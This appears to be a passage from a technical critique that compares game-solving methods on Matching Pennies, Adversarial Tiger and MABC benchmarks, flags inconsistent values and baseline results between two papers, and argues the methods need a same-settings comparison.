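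The Matching Pennies result may not test for unsafe joining. At horizon 10, the computed value is 2.0, while the 2025 paper gives 1.8, so the two values come from either different versions of the game or different ways of counting stages. If both players chose simultaneously at each of ten stages, the value would be 2.0. In that version, each stage has a unique solution in which both players randomise, and joining the stage solutions is harmless.

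CPI's tests did not include the sequential method. In the published figures, the sequential method does better on Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, where it reached an exploitability of 0.02 after 287 seconds, and CPI does better on MABC, where the sequential method took 1,377 seconds to reach 0.05. But the two papers report very different results for their shared baseline, the 2025 method. On Adversarial Tiger at horizon 10, it reached 0.05 after 7,648 seconds in one paper and 0.18 after 956 seconds in the other. Ranking the two newer methods would require running them with the same settings on the same machine.
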